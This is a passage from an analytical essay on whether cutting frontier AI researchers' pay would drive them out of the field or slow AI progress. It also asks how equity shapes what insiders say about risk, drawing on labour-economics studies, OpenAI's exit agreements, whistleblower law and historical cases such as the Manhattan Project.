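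The comparison is better for students who have not yet chosen a career, but halving pay might not deter many of them either. A job at $750,000 would still pay far more than most alternatives. Students also don't always follow pay. Computer scientists' wages rose after 2006 without the increase in enrolment that the model predicted, and Bound and colleagues say they do not know why.

Foreign researchers may be especially unlikely to leave. Bound and colleagues assume that American companies can hire as many foreign computer scientists as they want at American wages, because programmers from countries such as India could earn much less at home. An H-1B visa also ties its holder to the sponsoring employer. A foreign researcher whose realistic alternative is a job at home would therefore stay for relatively low pay, though one with a green card can look for other American jobs as freely as a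 citizen.

### Star inventors and taxes

Tax changes provide another test, because they can change what thousands of scientists take home without changing their work. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) used patent records to track inventors across eight rich countries between 1977 and 2000. It compared the top 1% of inventors, ranked mainly by how often later patents cited theirs, with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year, who were less likely to pay the top tax rate.

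When the share of income that top earners kept after tax rose by 1%, the number of foreign star inventors in a country rose by about 1%, while the number of home-grown stars who stayed rose by only about 0.03%. If a country raised its top rate from 40% to 50%, inventors would keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a fall of 17%, and the country would lose about 17% of its foreign stars and 0.5% of its own. Inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their company did much of its research there, which should make staff at the big San Francisco companies less likely to leave if their pay fell.

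Moving between American states is easier than emigrating. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, studied scientists in the top 5% by number of patents. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of star scientists towards it increased by 1.8% in the long run. Only a small part of the workforce moves in any year, so the number of star scientists in the state grew by about 0.4% a year. New York cut its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006. These estimates imply that the cut brought in about three more star scientists a year, or 30 after ten years, which is 2.6% of the state's total.

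Moretti and Wilson found that company scientists responded to personal taxes but academic scientists did not. They suggest that academics may care more about colleagues and prestige. If so, the researchers who moved from universities to AI companies were probably the academics who cared more about money, or who had better offers.

Most similar studies also find that foreigners move more readily than locals. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) lists migration elasticities of 1 for foreign footballers in Europe and 0.15 for home players, and of 1.6 for highly paid foreigners in Denmark and 0.02 for highly paid Danes. For American millionaires moving between states, the figure is 0.1.

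These findings don't show how many people would give up research, because a scientist who moves from New York to Texas still files patents. If AI pay fell worldwide, researchers could not move to a better-paid version of the same job, so they would probably respond less than these migrants did.

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, come closer to the question of who becomes an inventor at all, but they model career choice instead of measuring it. They linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. The best-paid 1% each earned more than $1.6 million a year and together received more than 22% of all inventors' income. The model predicts that a small change in top tax rates would hardly affect the amount of innovation. In the model, people who know they will be stars would become inventors anyway. Those who are unsure would gain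 from a tax cut only if they succeeded, and by then they would be rich enough that an extra dollar would matter little to them.

The same logic should apply to a small cut in multimillion-dollar pay, but it may not apply to an 80% cut. Bell and colleagues also warn that they have not tested the assumptions behind the prediction.

### An experiment with one employer

Researchers have tested directly how pay affects recruitment, though in very different jobs. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the Mexican government's 2011 recruitment of 350 agents to find out what poor and often violent districts needed. Some sites, chosen at random, advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (about $500), and the others advertised 3,750 pesos. The higher wage, 33% above the lower one, attracted 26% more applicants and raised by 35% the proportion of chosen candidates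 who filled a post. Together these increases imply an elasticity of about 2.15.

That is the elasticity facing a single employer. If one frontier AI company faced the same elasticity and halved its pay, it would lose about 77% of its staff and potential recruits, many of them presumably to rivals. The table lists the main estimates.

| | Choice that people faced | Response to a 1% change in pay |
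|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó and colleagues | Taking a job with one employer | About 2% |
| Moretti and Wilson | Moving between American states | 0.4% of the state's star scientists each year |
| Akcigit and colleagues, tax study | Moving between countries | About 1% of foreign stars, 0.03% of home-grown stars |
| Bound and colleagues | Working in computing or another technical job, long run | About 5.4% |
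| Bound and colleagues | Choosing a computer science degree | About 11.6% |
| Ryoo and Rosen, as reported by Bound and colleagues | Choosing an engineering degree | 2.5% to 4.5% |

No row covers people who would have to give up both the work and most of their income. A reasonable guess is an elasticity of about 0.2 for the first halving of pay at every frontier AI company, since few researchers could earn even half their current pay elsewhere. The elasticity would rise steeply as pay neared what they could get elsewhere. It should also be higher for new recruits than for existing staff, who have friends at work and skills that other employers value less.

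### Who would leave first

Ewa was the first of the three to leave because she needed extra pay for doing work she thought wrong. In the Swiss experiment on dishonest work, people with fewer scruples likewise took the bad job for less money. But who leaves first also depends on outside options. Suppose a fourth researcher, Felix, has no moral objection and a $1 million offer from a hedge fund. He would leave when pay fell to $750,000, before Ewa did. An engineer who speeds up training may well have offers like Felix's, while a safety researcher's alternative may be a charity that pays much less.

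Dal Bó and colleagues set out a model for their experiment that helps explain who stays. A candidate accepts the job if

*w* + *π* ≥ *v* + *e*

where *w* is the wage, *π* the value the person puts on serving the public, *v* what their abilities are worth to other employers, and *e* the luck of whatever other offers turn up. Rearranged, this is the formula for reservation pay, with *v* + *e* as the outside option and *π* as the job's other advantages.

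If ability and motivation are unrelated, higher pay attracts people who are more able but less motivated on average, and a pay cut does the reverse. But if the most motivated people are also the most able, and their outside offers are good enough to outweigh their motivation, a pay cut will drive them away first. In that case, higher pay attracts people who are both more able and more motivated on average.

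In Mexico, higher pay attracted applicants who were both more able and more motivated by public service, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from a network of poverty researchers. Applicants at the higher-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations better on an IQ test, had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. The motivation scores came from questionnaires answered by people who wanted a job, and the experiment did not test whether the abler applicants worked better once hired.

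Another result is relevant to people like Ewa. At the lower wage, candidates were 50 percentage points less likely to accept a job in the least developed municipality than in the most developed one. At the higher wage, the municipality's level of development made no difference. High pay can apparently lead people to accept a job despite its drawbacks, so if AI pay fell, misgivings that now seem to have little effect on careers might start to matter.

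Two experiments with African health workers produced conflicting results about motivation. One of them, *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020), studied recruitment for a new health job in Zambia. Recruiters advertised the job in some places as a way to advance a career and in others as a chance to serve the community. The career advertisement attracted applicants who cared less about others on average. But the most talented applicants it attracted were just as public-spirited, and recruiters hired from this group. Those hired did more for their patients, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

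Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied how much candidates in Uganda expected to earn in a new job as a village health promoter. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made posts easier to fill, but people also took them as a sign that the job did less good for the community. That put off the most public-spirited candidates, and public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

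The Zambian recruiters could pick talented and caring people out of a weaker pool, while in Uganda many of the best candidates never applied. Frontier AI companies also choose from a large number of applicants, as the Zambian recruiters did, but they have no reliable test of motives. High pay may also put off the people Deserranno worried about, and some idealists who now dismiss the companies as mercenary might apply if they paid less. However, a 33% raise for a job paying a few hundred dollars a month is weak evidence about packages worth millions, and neither African study involved work that its own staff thought might be dangerous.

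Motivation is also harder to interpret in AI. Public service motivation means roughly one thing in a village clinic, but a researcher who would build frontier models for very little might want to cure disease, make the models safe, run enormous experiments or see machines replace people. After a pay cut, all of them would be more likely to stay than people who feel neutral or uneasy about the work. Safety researchers who, like Joe Carlsmith, believe they can do good inside a company would mostly stay, but the company would lose some of its internal critics as those who feel complicit left.

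Companies could check cheaply whether this is right by asking staff in confidence what pay they would accept if every rival paid the same, then comparing the answers by team and by how dangerous people think the work is. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would be better evidence than anything now public.

### How pay could fall

The most likely cause of a large pay cut is a fall in share prices. Suppose Carl's $1.5 million consists of a $325,000 salary, the median in OpenAI's San Francisco visa filings, and $1,175,000 in stock. If the share price fell by 80%, his pay would drop to $560,000, a cut of 63%. If share prices fell across the whole industry, rivals' offers would shrink too, so the effect would be much like that of the general cut in the example. The company could make up the loss by granting him five times as many shares, but that would dilute its other shareholders' stakes.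 It might also have less money for research, in which case some people would lose their jobs even if they would accept lower pay.

Governments could lower take-home pay through taxes. Suppose the only tax were 70% of income above $500,000. A researcher on $1.5 million would keep $800,000, so Carl, Dina and Ewa would all stay, and the government would collect $700,000 from each of them. At a rate of 90% they would keep $600,000, and Ewa would leave. The tax would also apply to hedge funds. At the 70% rate, Felix would keep $650,000 of his $1 million offer, compared with $800,000 at the AI company, so he would stay too, whereas a pay cut confined to AI would push him out of the field.

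If only one country raised taxes, it would risk losing foreign researchers in particular. Sweden's top rate was 75% in 2015, counting income, payroll and consumption taxes, compared with 48% in the United States. The Rolling Stones left England for France in the early 1970s, when British top rates were well above 90%. Some countries use low tax rates to attract highly paid foreigners. Denmark introduced a flat 30% income tax for them in the early 1990s, and Portugal has offered foreigners 20%. Kleven and colleagues warn that musicians and sports stars may be unusually mobile, since their skills are rarely tied to one place. Researchers who depend on a company's computers are less mobile, unless the company moves too or has a laboratory abroad.

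A legal cap on pay would be harder to enforce. Technology companies already spend billions on deals to hire a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up, and they could use such deals to pay researchers above the cap. If companies agreed on a cap among themselves, they would probably break competition law, which exists partly to stop employers from jointly holding down wages.

Researchers might also respond to a pay cap by founding companies. According to *Defensive Hiring*, established firms sometimes pay researchers above the market rate to keep them away from competitors. Where established firms spend more on research, fewer new firms appear in the same industry, and the pattern is stronger where the supply of researchers responds less to pay. A cap could therefore lead talented people to join new AI companies, and the number working on AI might hardly change.

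### The argument for restraint

The best-known recent argument for pay restraint is *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (2026), an essay first published in Nature by Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, who want to protect science. They cite a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one start-up founder, and argue that such pay rests on the myth of the lone genius. Papers by larger teams have more influence, even after allowing for self-citation, and discoveries such as gravitational waves came from large collaborations that built on decades of shared work.

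They advise universities and public laboratories not to try to match the companies' pay. They think universities should instead raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs, limit the growth of star professors' pay, and offer freedom and public purpose that companies can't. As evidence that this can work, they say scientists accept about 20% less pay from companies that let them publish.

Raising junior pay would direct money to the group that leaves most often, since academics under 40 left for industry about six times as often as older ones. For the highest-paid researchers, a willingness to accept 20% less for academic freedom would not close the gap, because a university would still have to offer $1.2 million to match $1.5 million. That willingness could make more difference for researchers whose company offers are only a little above academic salaries.

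The essay's case against star pay is weaker, because one person can still matter a great deal to a team even though large teams do better on average. The essay is about the health of science, and Sanders and Schneier do not propose lower pay as a way to slow dangerous research. Anyone making that case would also have to show that fewer researchers would mean slower progress.

### Would fewer researchers slow AI?

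Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat AI progress as something that computing power and researchers produce together:

*Y* = *cK*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*)

*Y* is output, such as papers, patents or scores on standard tests. *K* is computing power, *L* the number of researchers and *c* their productivity. The exponent *α* is the percentage by which output rises when computing power rises by 1%. They set *α* at about 0.2 because American research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. With that figure, the formula roughly fits several decades of progress, and fits much better than the assumption that AI advances in proportion to computing power.

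With *α* at 0.2, losing 13% of researchers would reduce output by about 11%, and losing half would reduce it by 43%. But the 0.2 estimate comes from research organisations of all kinds, and frontier AI companies spend far more heavily on computers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and Sanders and Schneier give an expected total of $650 billion for 2026, driven by data centres and other infrastructure. If *α* were 0.8, losing 13% of researchers would reduce output by less than 3%, and losing half would reduce it by 13%.

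Lower pay could even speed up AI development, because companies could spend the savings on chips. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1.5 million each and spends $3 billion a year on computing. It halves their pay, 13% of them leave, and it spends the $850 million it saves on 28% more computing power. Output falls by about 6% if *α* is 0.2 and rises by about 6% if *α* is 0.5.

Most of the pay is stock, so cutting it would not directly save much cash, but the company could sell the shares to investors instead. A tax on researchers' incomes would avoid this problem, because the government would get the money.

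The formula also treats all researchers as equally productive. Among the inventors in the tax study by Akcigit and colleagues, those in the top 1% averaged 1,019 lifetime citations, against an average of 42 for all inventors, so the top 1% received about a quarter of all citations. If AI research were as uneven, losing 13% of the staff would cut output by about a tenth if all the stars stayed, and by about a third if they all left. Stars earn the most rent, but they also have the best outside offers and the best chance of raising money for a start-up, so they would not necessarily be the last to leave.

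AI systems that do research make all these estimates less certain. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by the company's own models. But AI may be able to replace departing researchers much sooner than universities could train new ones.

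The effect of departures would depend on whether AI agents could take over the work of the researchers who left. If they could, a company that lost 130 of its 1,000 researchers might hardly slow down. But if every agent needs a person to choose its problems and check its results, each of the remaining 870 would have to supervise 15% more agents, and the company would slow down if they were already supervising as many as they could. Those researchers would then become more valuable, and companies would have reason to raise their pay again.

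Researchers' beliefs about automation affect the pay they would accept. Suppose Carl, Dina and Ewa come to expect that AI will reduce their pay outside the field from $400,000 to $100,000. Carl's reservation pay falls to $100,000 and Ewa's to $400,000, while Dina would in principle give up the $100,000 outside salary and pay another $50,000 to keep working on frontier models. If their pay were then cut by 80%, to $300,000, only Ewa would leave.

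## Does owning stock change what insiders believe and say?

Even if very few researchers would leave over pay, owning stock may affect what they believe about the dangers of their work and what they tell outsiders. A researcher who privately thinks a model is dangerous may keep quiet to protect her shares. Owning the shares may instead lead her to sincerely judge the model safer than she otherwise would. Legal protection for whistleblowers can help a researcher who is hiding a worry, but not one who has sincerely stopped worrying.

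### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The people who decide whether a new model is safe to release receive equity like their colleagues. Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, proposes paying them in cash instead. He argues that their equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so they could lose huge sums by raising the alarm.

Suppose an evaluator owns $10 million of stock, and holding back a model would cut the share price by 5%, costing her $500,000. If releasing the model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve the share price, her expected loss from the release is $50,000. Her stock gives her a financial reason to be careful, but one ten times as strong to approve the model. If she had only a salary, neither outcome would change her wealth, provided she kept her job.

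Some commenters on Scholl's post thought companies might not have the cash. One estimated that mid-level researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them wholly in cash would cost another $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and that a successful company can sell shares to investors to pay its staff. The replies are convincing. At OpenAI's average of about $1.5 million in stock per employee, paying 100 evaluators in cash instead would cost $150 million a year, less than 0.3% of the roughly $56 billion annual cash burn in OpenAI's forecasts.

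It is hard to decide who counts as an evaluator. The obvious candidates are safety staff, the testers who attack models to find weaknesses, and the company's leaders. But each of Anthropic's founders already holds about $19 billion in stock, so paying them only in cash would barely reduce their interest in the share price. An evaluator with no stock might report to someone who would lose nearly $1 billion if the price fell by 5%. One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy staff held equity, so that many people inside the company could judge the risks without a stake, but thought this might be too expensive.

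Another objection to paying evaluators in cash is that they should have as much to lose as their colleagues. If stopping a model costs them money, other staff will take the decision more seriously and see them as part of the team. A critic replied that a company should act on the evaluator's estimate of the risk, regardless of how loyal she seems or how much money she loses by giving it. The commenter who raised the objection agreed but doubted that real companies work that way, and still favoured cash on balance.

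Paying evaluators in cash instead of stock could also change who takes the job. Someone who expects the company's stock to rise tenfold would want a lot of cash to replace it, while someone who doubts the company's prospects, or cares little about money, would accept less. The evaluators might then be more sceptical, but able people could also move to better-paid work on making models more powerful. One suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. It would reward caution, but someone would have to judge whether the condition had been met, perhaps decades later.

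### Stock options at firms that misreported

No published study has compared AI evaluators with and without stock, so the evidence comes from other industries. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looked at 663 American firms whose shareholders sued them over misleading accounts between 1996 and 2011. Such accounts usually overstate profits, which raises the share price and makes employees' options more valuable until the misreporting is discovered.

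Firms that misreported gave ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares while the misreporting lasted, compared with 1.62% at similar firms, according to Posner (2016). Their grants were smaller before the misreporting began and after it came to light than while it lasted. Firms where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at firms where nobody did.

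These figures fit the idea that options keep employees quiet, since false accounts involve facts that some employees are likely to know. But Call and colleagues could not observe why anyone spoke up or stayed quiet. A firm with an inflated share price may grant more options because they are a cheap way to pay people, and staff who believed the false accounts would have had nothing to report. Richard Sloan, in a published discussion of the paper, calls the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects.

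In theory, stock could also encourage people to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that long-term owners gain when someone stops a fraud early, though it also cites research that found the opposite. How long people must hold their stock may therefore matter. A researcher who cannot sell for five years loses money if a danger emerges in three, while one who sells at the next tender offer does not.

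### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) gives better evidence on what insiders believed. Before 2007, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and many people later assumed the bankers had known the housing market would collapse. The study tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. A banker who expected a crash could have kept quiet at work to protect a bonus, but would have had good reason not to buy a bigger house.

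They took 400 mid-level securitisers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the guest list of the industry's main conference in 2006, and traced their property deals in public records. The comparison groups were 400 analysts who covered the shares of large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The table gives average yearly rates for 2004 to 2006, when prices were rising fastest.

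| Per 100 homeowners, each year | Securitisers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

The securitisers bought more and sold slightly less, the opposite of what people expecting a crash would do. Only the gap in purchases between securitisers and analysts in 2005 was clearly too large to be chance. That gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, though this comparison rests on just 52 people. Over the whole decade, the securitisers did significantly worse on their homes than either other group.

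Most of these bankers therefore seem to have been sincerely wrong about house prices, though they may still have doubted their own products. Emails that came out in later lawsuits show some traders calling the securities garbage, and a banker could expect house prices to hold up while knowing that particular loans were bad. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways.

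The study also cannot show that money caused the mistake. Bonuses may have made the bankers optimistic, but optimists may also have been more likely to go into the mortgage business. The same uncertainty applies to frontier AI companies, which attract people who already think the work is safe or worth the risk.

The method is difficult to apply to AI. Many Anthropic employees kept shares they could have sold in early 2026, which suggests they believed in the company's prospects. But Cheng and colleagues avoided using people's trades in their own employer's stock, because loyalty can influence those trades. Employees could also be confident in the company's value and still think its product might kill everyone, since no investment would pay off after extinction. Choices that depend on a long future, such as how much researchers save for retirement, might be better evidence of their beliefs.

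### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest evidence of an AI company using stock to keep former staff quiet comes from OpenAI. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper's May 2024 report in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers forbade departing staff from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. An employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

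Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing about $2 million in equity, by his estimate around 85% of his family's wealth. He had already decided to leave, so signing would not have affected his work, his colleagues or his access to computers, and his choice is therefore cleaner evidence than almost any move between companies. It suggests that he valued his freedom to criticise OpenAI at close to $2 million, unless he doubted that the company would take his equity.

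Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat to cancel former staff's vested equity, and should have. Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for staff equity and gave it sweeping powers. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

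Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI released a majority of past employees from these clauses, so signing was probably common. Some of those who signed may have had nothing critical to say. Others may have decided that $2 million mattered more to them than voicing views that would make little difference. Either way, outsiders could not conclude that former employees were content just because few of them criticised OpenAI.

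The reversal protects only vested stock, so an outspoken researcher who is dismissed can still lose millions. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining employees will conclude that speaking up is risky.

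### What the law protects now

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and most of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

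California has since closed part of this gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars companies from using any rule or contract to stop employees disclosing a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An exit agreement like OpenAI's could therefore not lawfully block such a report. But the law does not list journalists or the public among the people an employee may tell, so it would not clearly protect the open criticism Kokotajlo wanted to be free to make.

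SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the harm arises in certain ways, such as AI helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law protects employees who report such risks only if they are responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, a group the law defines vaguely. All employees can report breaches of the law itself, including false public statements about catastrophic risk. Contractors, who often do safety testing, have no protection.

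The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, but the employee can also sue for damages. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and brief their boards on those reports every quarter. That may help people who fear losing their jobs and unvested stock, as long as they remain anonymous.

Congress has not passed federal protection for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, weeks after Jacob Coxon's public warning about Anthropic. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover contractors and former employees, and would protect people who report a company's failure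 to respond to a specific danger, even where no other law forbids that failure. A separate House package could replace state rules with federal ones. It would bring California's frontier safety law under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Even a good law against retaliation would leave part of the financial motive for silence. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of vested stock and reveals a danger, and the share price falls 20% as a result. A court could give her back her job and any stock the company had taken, but not the $2 million she lost when the price fell. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and by 2016 it had paid one of them more than $30 million, but Grassley's bill offers no such reward.

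### Are people who warn about AI biased too?

People who are paid to warn about AI also have a financial interest in what they believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has paid him $600,000 a year and his colleague Nate Soares $235,000. Critics say that if they announced that the risk of extinction was tiny, donations would stop and both would lose their jobs. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero likewise depends on governments taking the danger seriously.

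The charge is fair, but the size of the incentive depends on how much a person would lose by changing their mind, which can be much less than their salary. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could probably earn more by going back to industry. If Yudkowsky could earn $400,000 as a writer, recanting would cost him $200,000 a year. A researcher with $10 million of unvested stock who resigned because she concluded that her work was too dangerous to continue would lose 50 times that yearly amount.

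The same is largely true of people who test models. The outside tester METR has offered senior researchers up to $450,000 a year, while OpenAI has offered $310,000 to $460,000 for similar work, plus perhaps $500,000 a year in equity. Both jobs pay well, but only the OpenAI tester holds stock that could fall after a bad test result. METR's staff benefit if the public thinks AI needs testing, but they have no stake in the result of any one test.

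Money is only one source of bias. Someone who has spent 20 years warning about AI would lose friends, standing and a sense of purpose by deciding it was safe. A founder of the automation start-up Mechanize argues that people's social circles influence them far more than money does. He accepts that he stands to gain much more from his views than Yudkowsky does, but says he was publicly sceptical of AI risk well before he thought of starting a company. Yudkowsky's main views go back about 20 years, long before he earned $600,000. Money therefore probably didn't create either man's beliefs, but it could still make them slower to notice if they were wrong.

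A donor once gave Yudkowsky cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind, which is the kind of help Scholl recommends for evaluators. Yudkowsky points out that he has already changed MIRI's direction twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible, that making it safe might be a separate problem. In the early 2020s he concluded that researchers would not solve that problem in time, and MIRI turned mainly to warning the public. Both changes show some independence from his funders, but both made him more alarmed, so they are weak evidence that he would admit it if the danger had shrunk.

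## Would the danger remain without the profit motive?

Paying evaluators in cash, or taking stock away from every researcher, would not address why companies and governments build dangerous systems. People who blame capitalism say investors drive the race. Their critics reply that any rivals would race, whatever the prize. Governments compete for security, agencies for budgets, and scientists for prestige and equipment, and all of them may take risks to get ahead. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and the reactors at Chernobyl. If the critics are right, a socialist government that feared a rival's AI could be as reckless as a private company facing a competitor.

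### Why rivals race

Suppose two developers are competing to build a system that will be worth $400 billion to whichever finishes first. If both are careful, or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it has an 80% chance. Each developer that hurries makes an accident more likely, which adds $50 billion to each one's expected losses. The table shows what a developer can expect to gain.

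| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $200 billion | $30 billion |
| Developer hurries | $270 billion | $100 billion |

Hurrying is worth $70 billion more than being careful, whatever the rival does. Both therefore hurry, and each can expect $100 billion when it could have had $200 billion. More generally, a developer gains by hurrying if

(*w* − ½)*V* > *L*

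where *w* is its chance of winning if it alone hurries, *V* is the value of the prize, and *L* is the loss it expects from the extra risk it creates. The prize could be profit, military superiority or fame, so the same trap exists without a market.

Defenders of the capitalism argument can accept all this and still say that markets make the numbers worse. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, while a government has to deal with the damage to everyone. If a government put *L* at $150 billion, it would be careful. A company also gains by replacing workers with machines, but a government would have to support the unemployed and might lose their votes. Above all, investors will put hundreds of billions of dollars into the race because they will own the result, whereas officials who spent as much would get little of the benefit.

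### The Manhattan Project

The American government built the atomic bomb in about three years for roughly $2 billion, or about $36 billion in today's money. Profit played little part. Geiger describes how the government hired universities on the principle of "no-loss and no-gain", paying their direct costs and something towards overheads. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

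Pay was modest at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. The laboratory put many young scientists on a national scale based on their degrees and how long ago they had earned them. Others kept their previous salaries, except that professors on ten-month salaries received the same monthly rate for twelve months. For most of the first year, the laboratory had no approved system of raises, and salaries above $400 a month (about $90,000 a year in today's money) were virtually frozen. Technicians without degrees often earned more than young physicists, because the laboratory had to match the going rate for their skills.

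The staff also gave up a good deal of freedom. Censors read their mail, and for the first year and a half they could not travel far or see friends outside the project. Many worked well over 48 hours a week without overtime pay. Even so, many senior scientists were eager to join, and the laboratory's workforce doubled about every nine months. The isolation put off technical and office staff more than scientists, who found the work interesting and important.

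But the war had left scientists with worse alternatives. A physicist who refused would probably have done other war work for similar pay, since the government controlled wages across the economy, and a young man might have gone into the army. In February 1944 the War Department stopped protecting its contractors' staff under 22 from the draft. The army then called up the laboratory's youngest scientists and sent them back to Los Alamos in uniform. The project shows that a government can assemble brilliant scientists cheaply when their alternatives are poor and the cause seems urgent. This would be much harder in peacetime, with companies offering millions.

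Money mattered more to the rest of the Manhattan Project's workforce. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, more than 600,000 people worked on the project by some estimates, most of them without knowing its purpose, and job opportunities were among the main reasons people joined.

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team, wanted a bomb that would deter Hitler from using one, according to *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say its real purpose was to keep the Russians in check. He stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, he recalled in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*.

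Late that year an American intelligence team found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project, and Rotblat resigned. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why, so he agreed to say he wanted to be nearer his family. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear the Germans would fail.

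The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The laboratory paid its salaried staff about $175,000 that June, up from $160,000 a year earlier, and tested the first bomb in July. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that colleagues most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

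These motives would have been enough to finish the bomb without anyone getting rich. But the case is weaker evidence that scientists will keep working after their original reason is gone, because Japan was still fighting and the officials who silenced Rotblat had made it harder for his colleagues to learn what he knew about Germany.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better test, because it had no market and ran for decades in peacetime. At about the time President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive programme in November 1969, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger one that would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and broke it for about 20 years.

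In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes much of that decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist seeking funds. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov, who had friends in the West, saw what genetic engineering could do and wanted his country to catch up. He supposedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

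The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists interviewed for a history of the programme considered Ovchinnikov its most influential promoter. Several said that he had no personal interest in weapons, and wanted political power and money to distribute to scientists he favoured. He could have achieved little without the generals, who had the final say on new weapons and worried about American strength. Intelligence officers often exaggerated that strength, which helped win money for arms.

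The KGB told scientists joining the Soviet biological weapons programme that the Americans were still secretly making such weapons. The United States may have encouraged this belief with false hints, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet Union was therefore racing against a rival that had already stopped, because a government will hurry if it has reason to believe it has a competitor, even when it doesn't.

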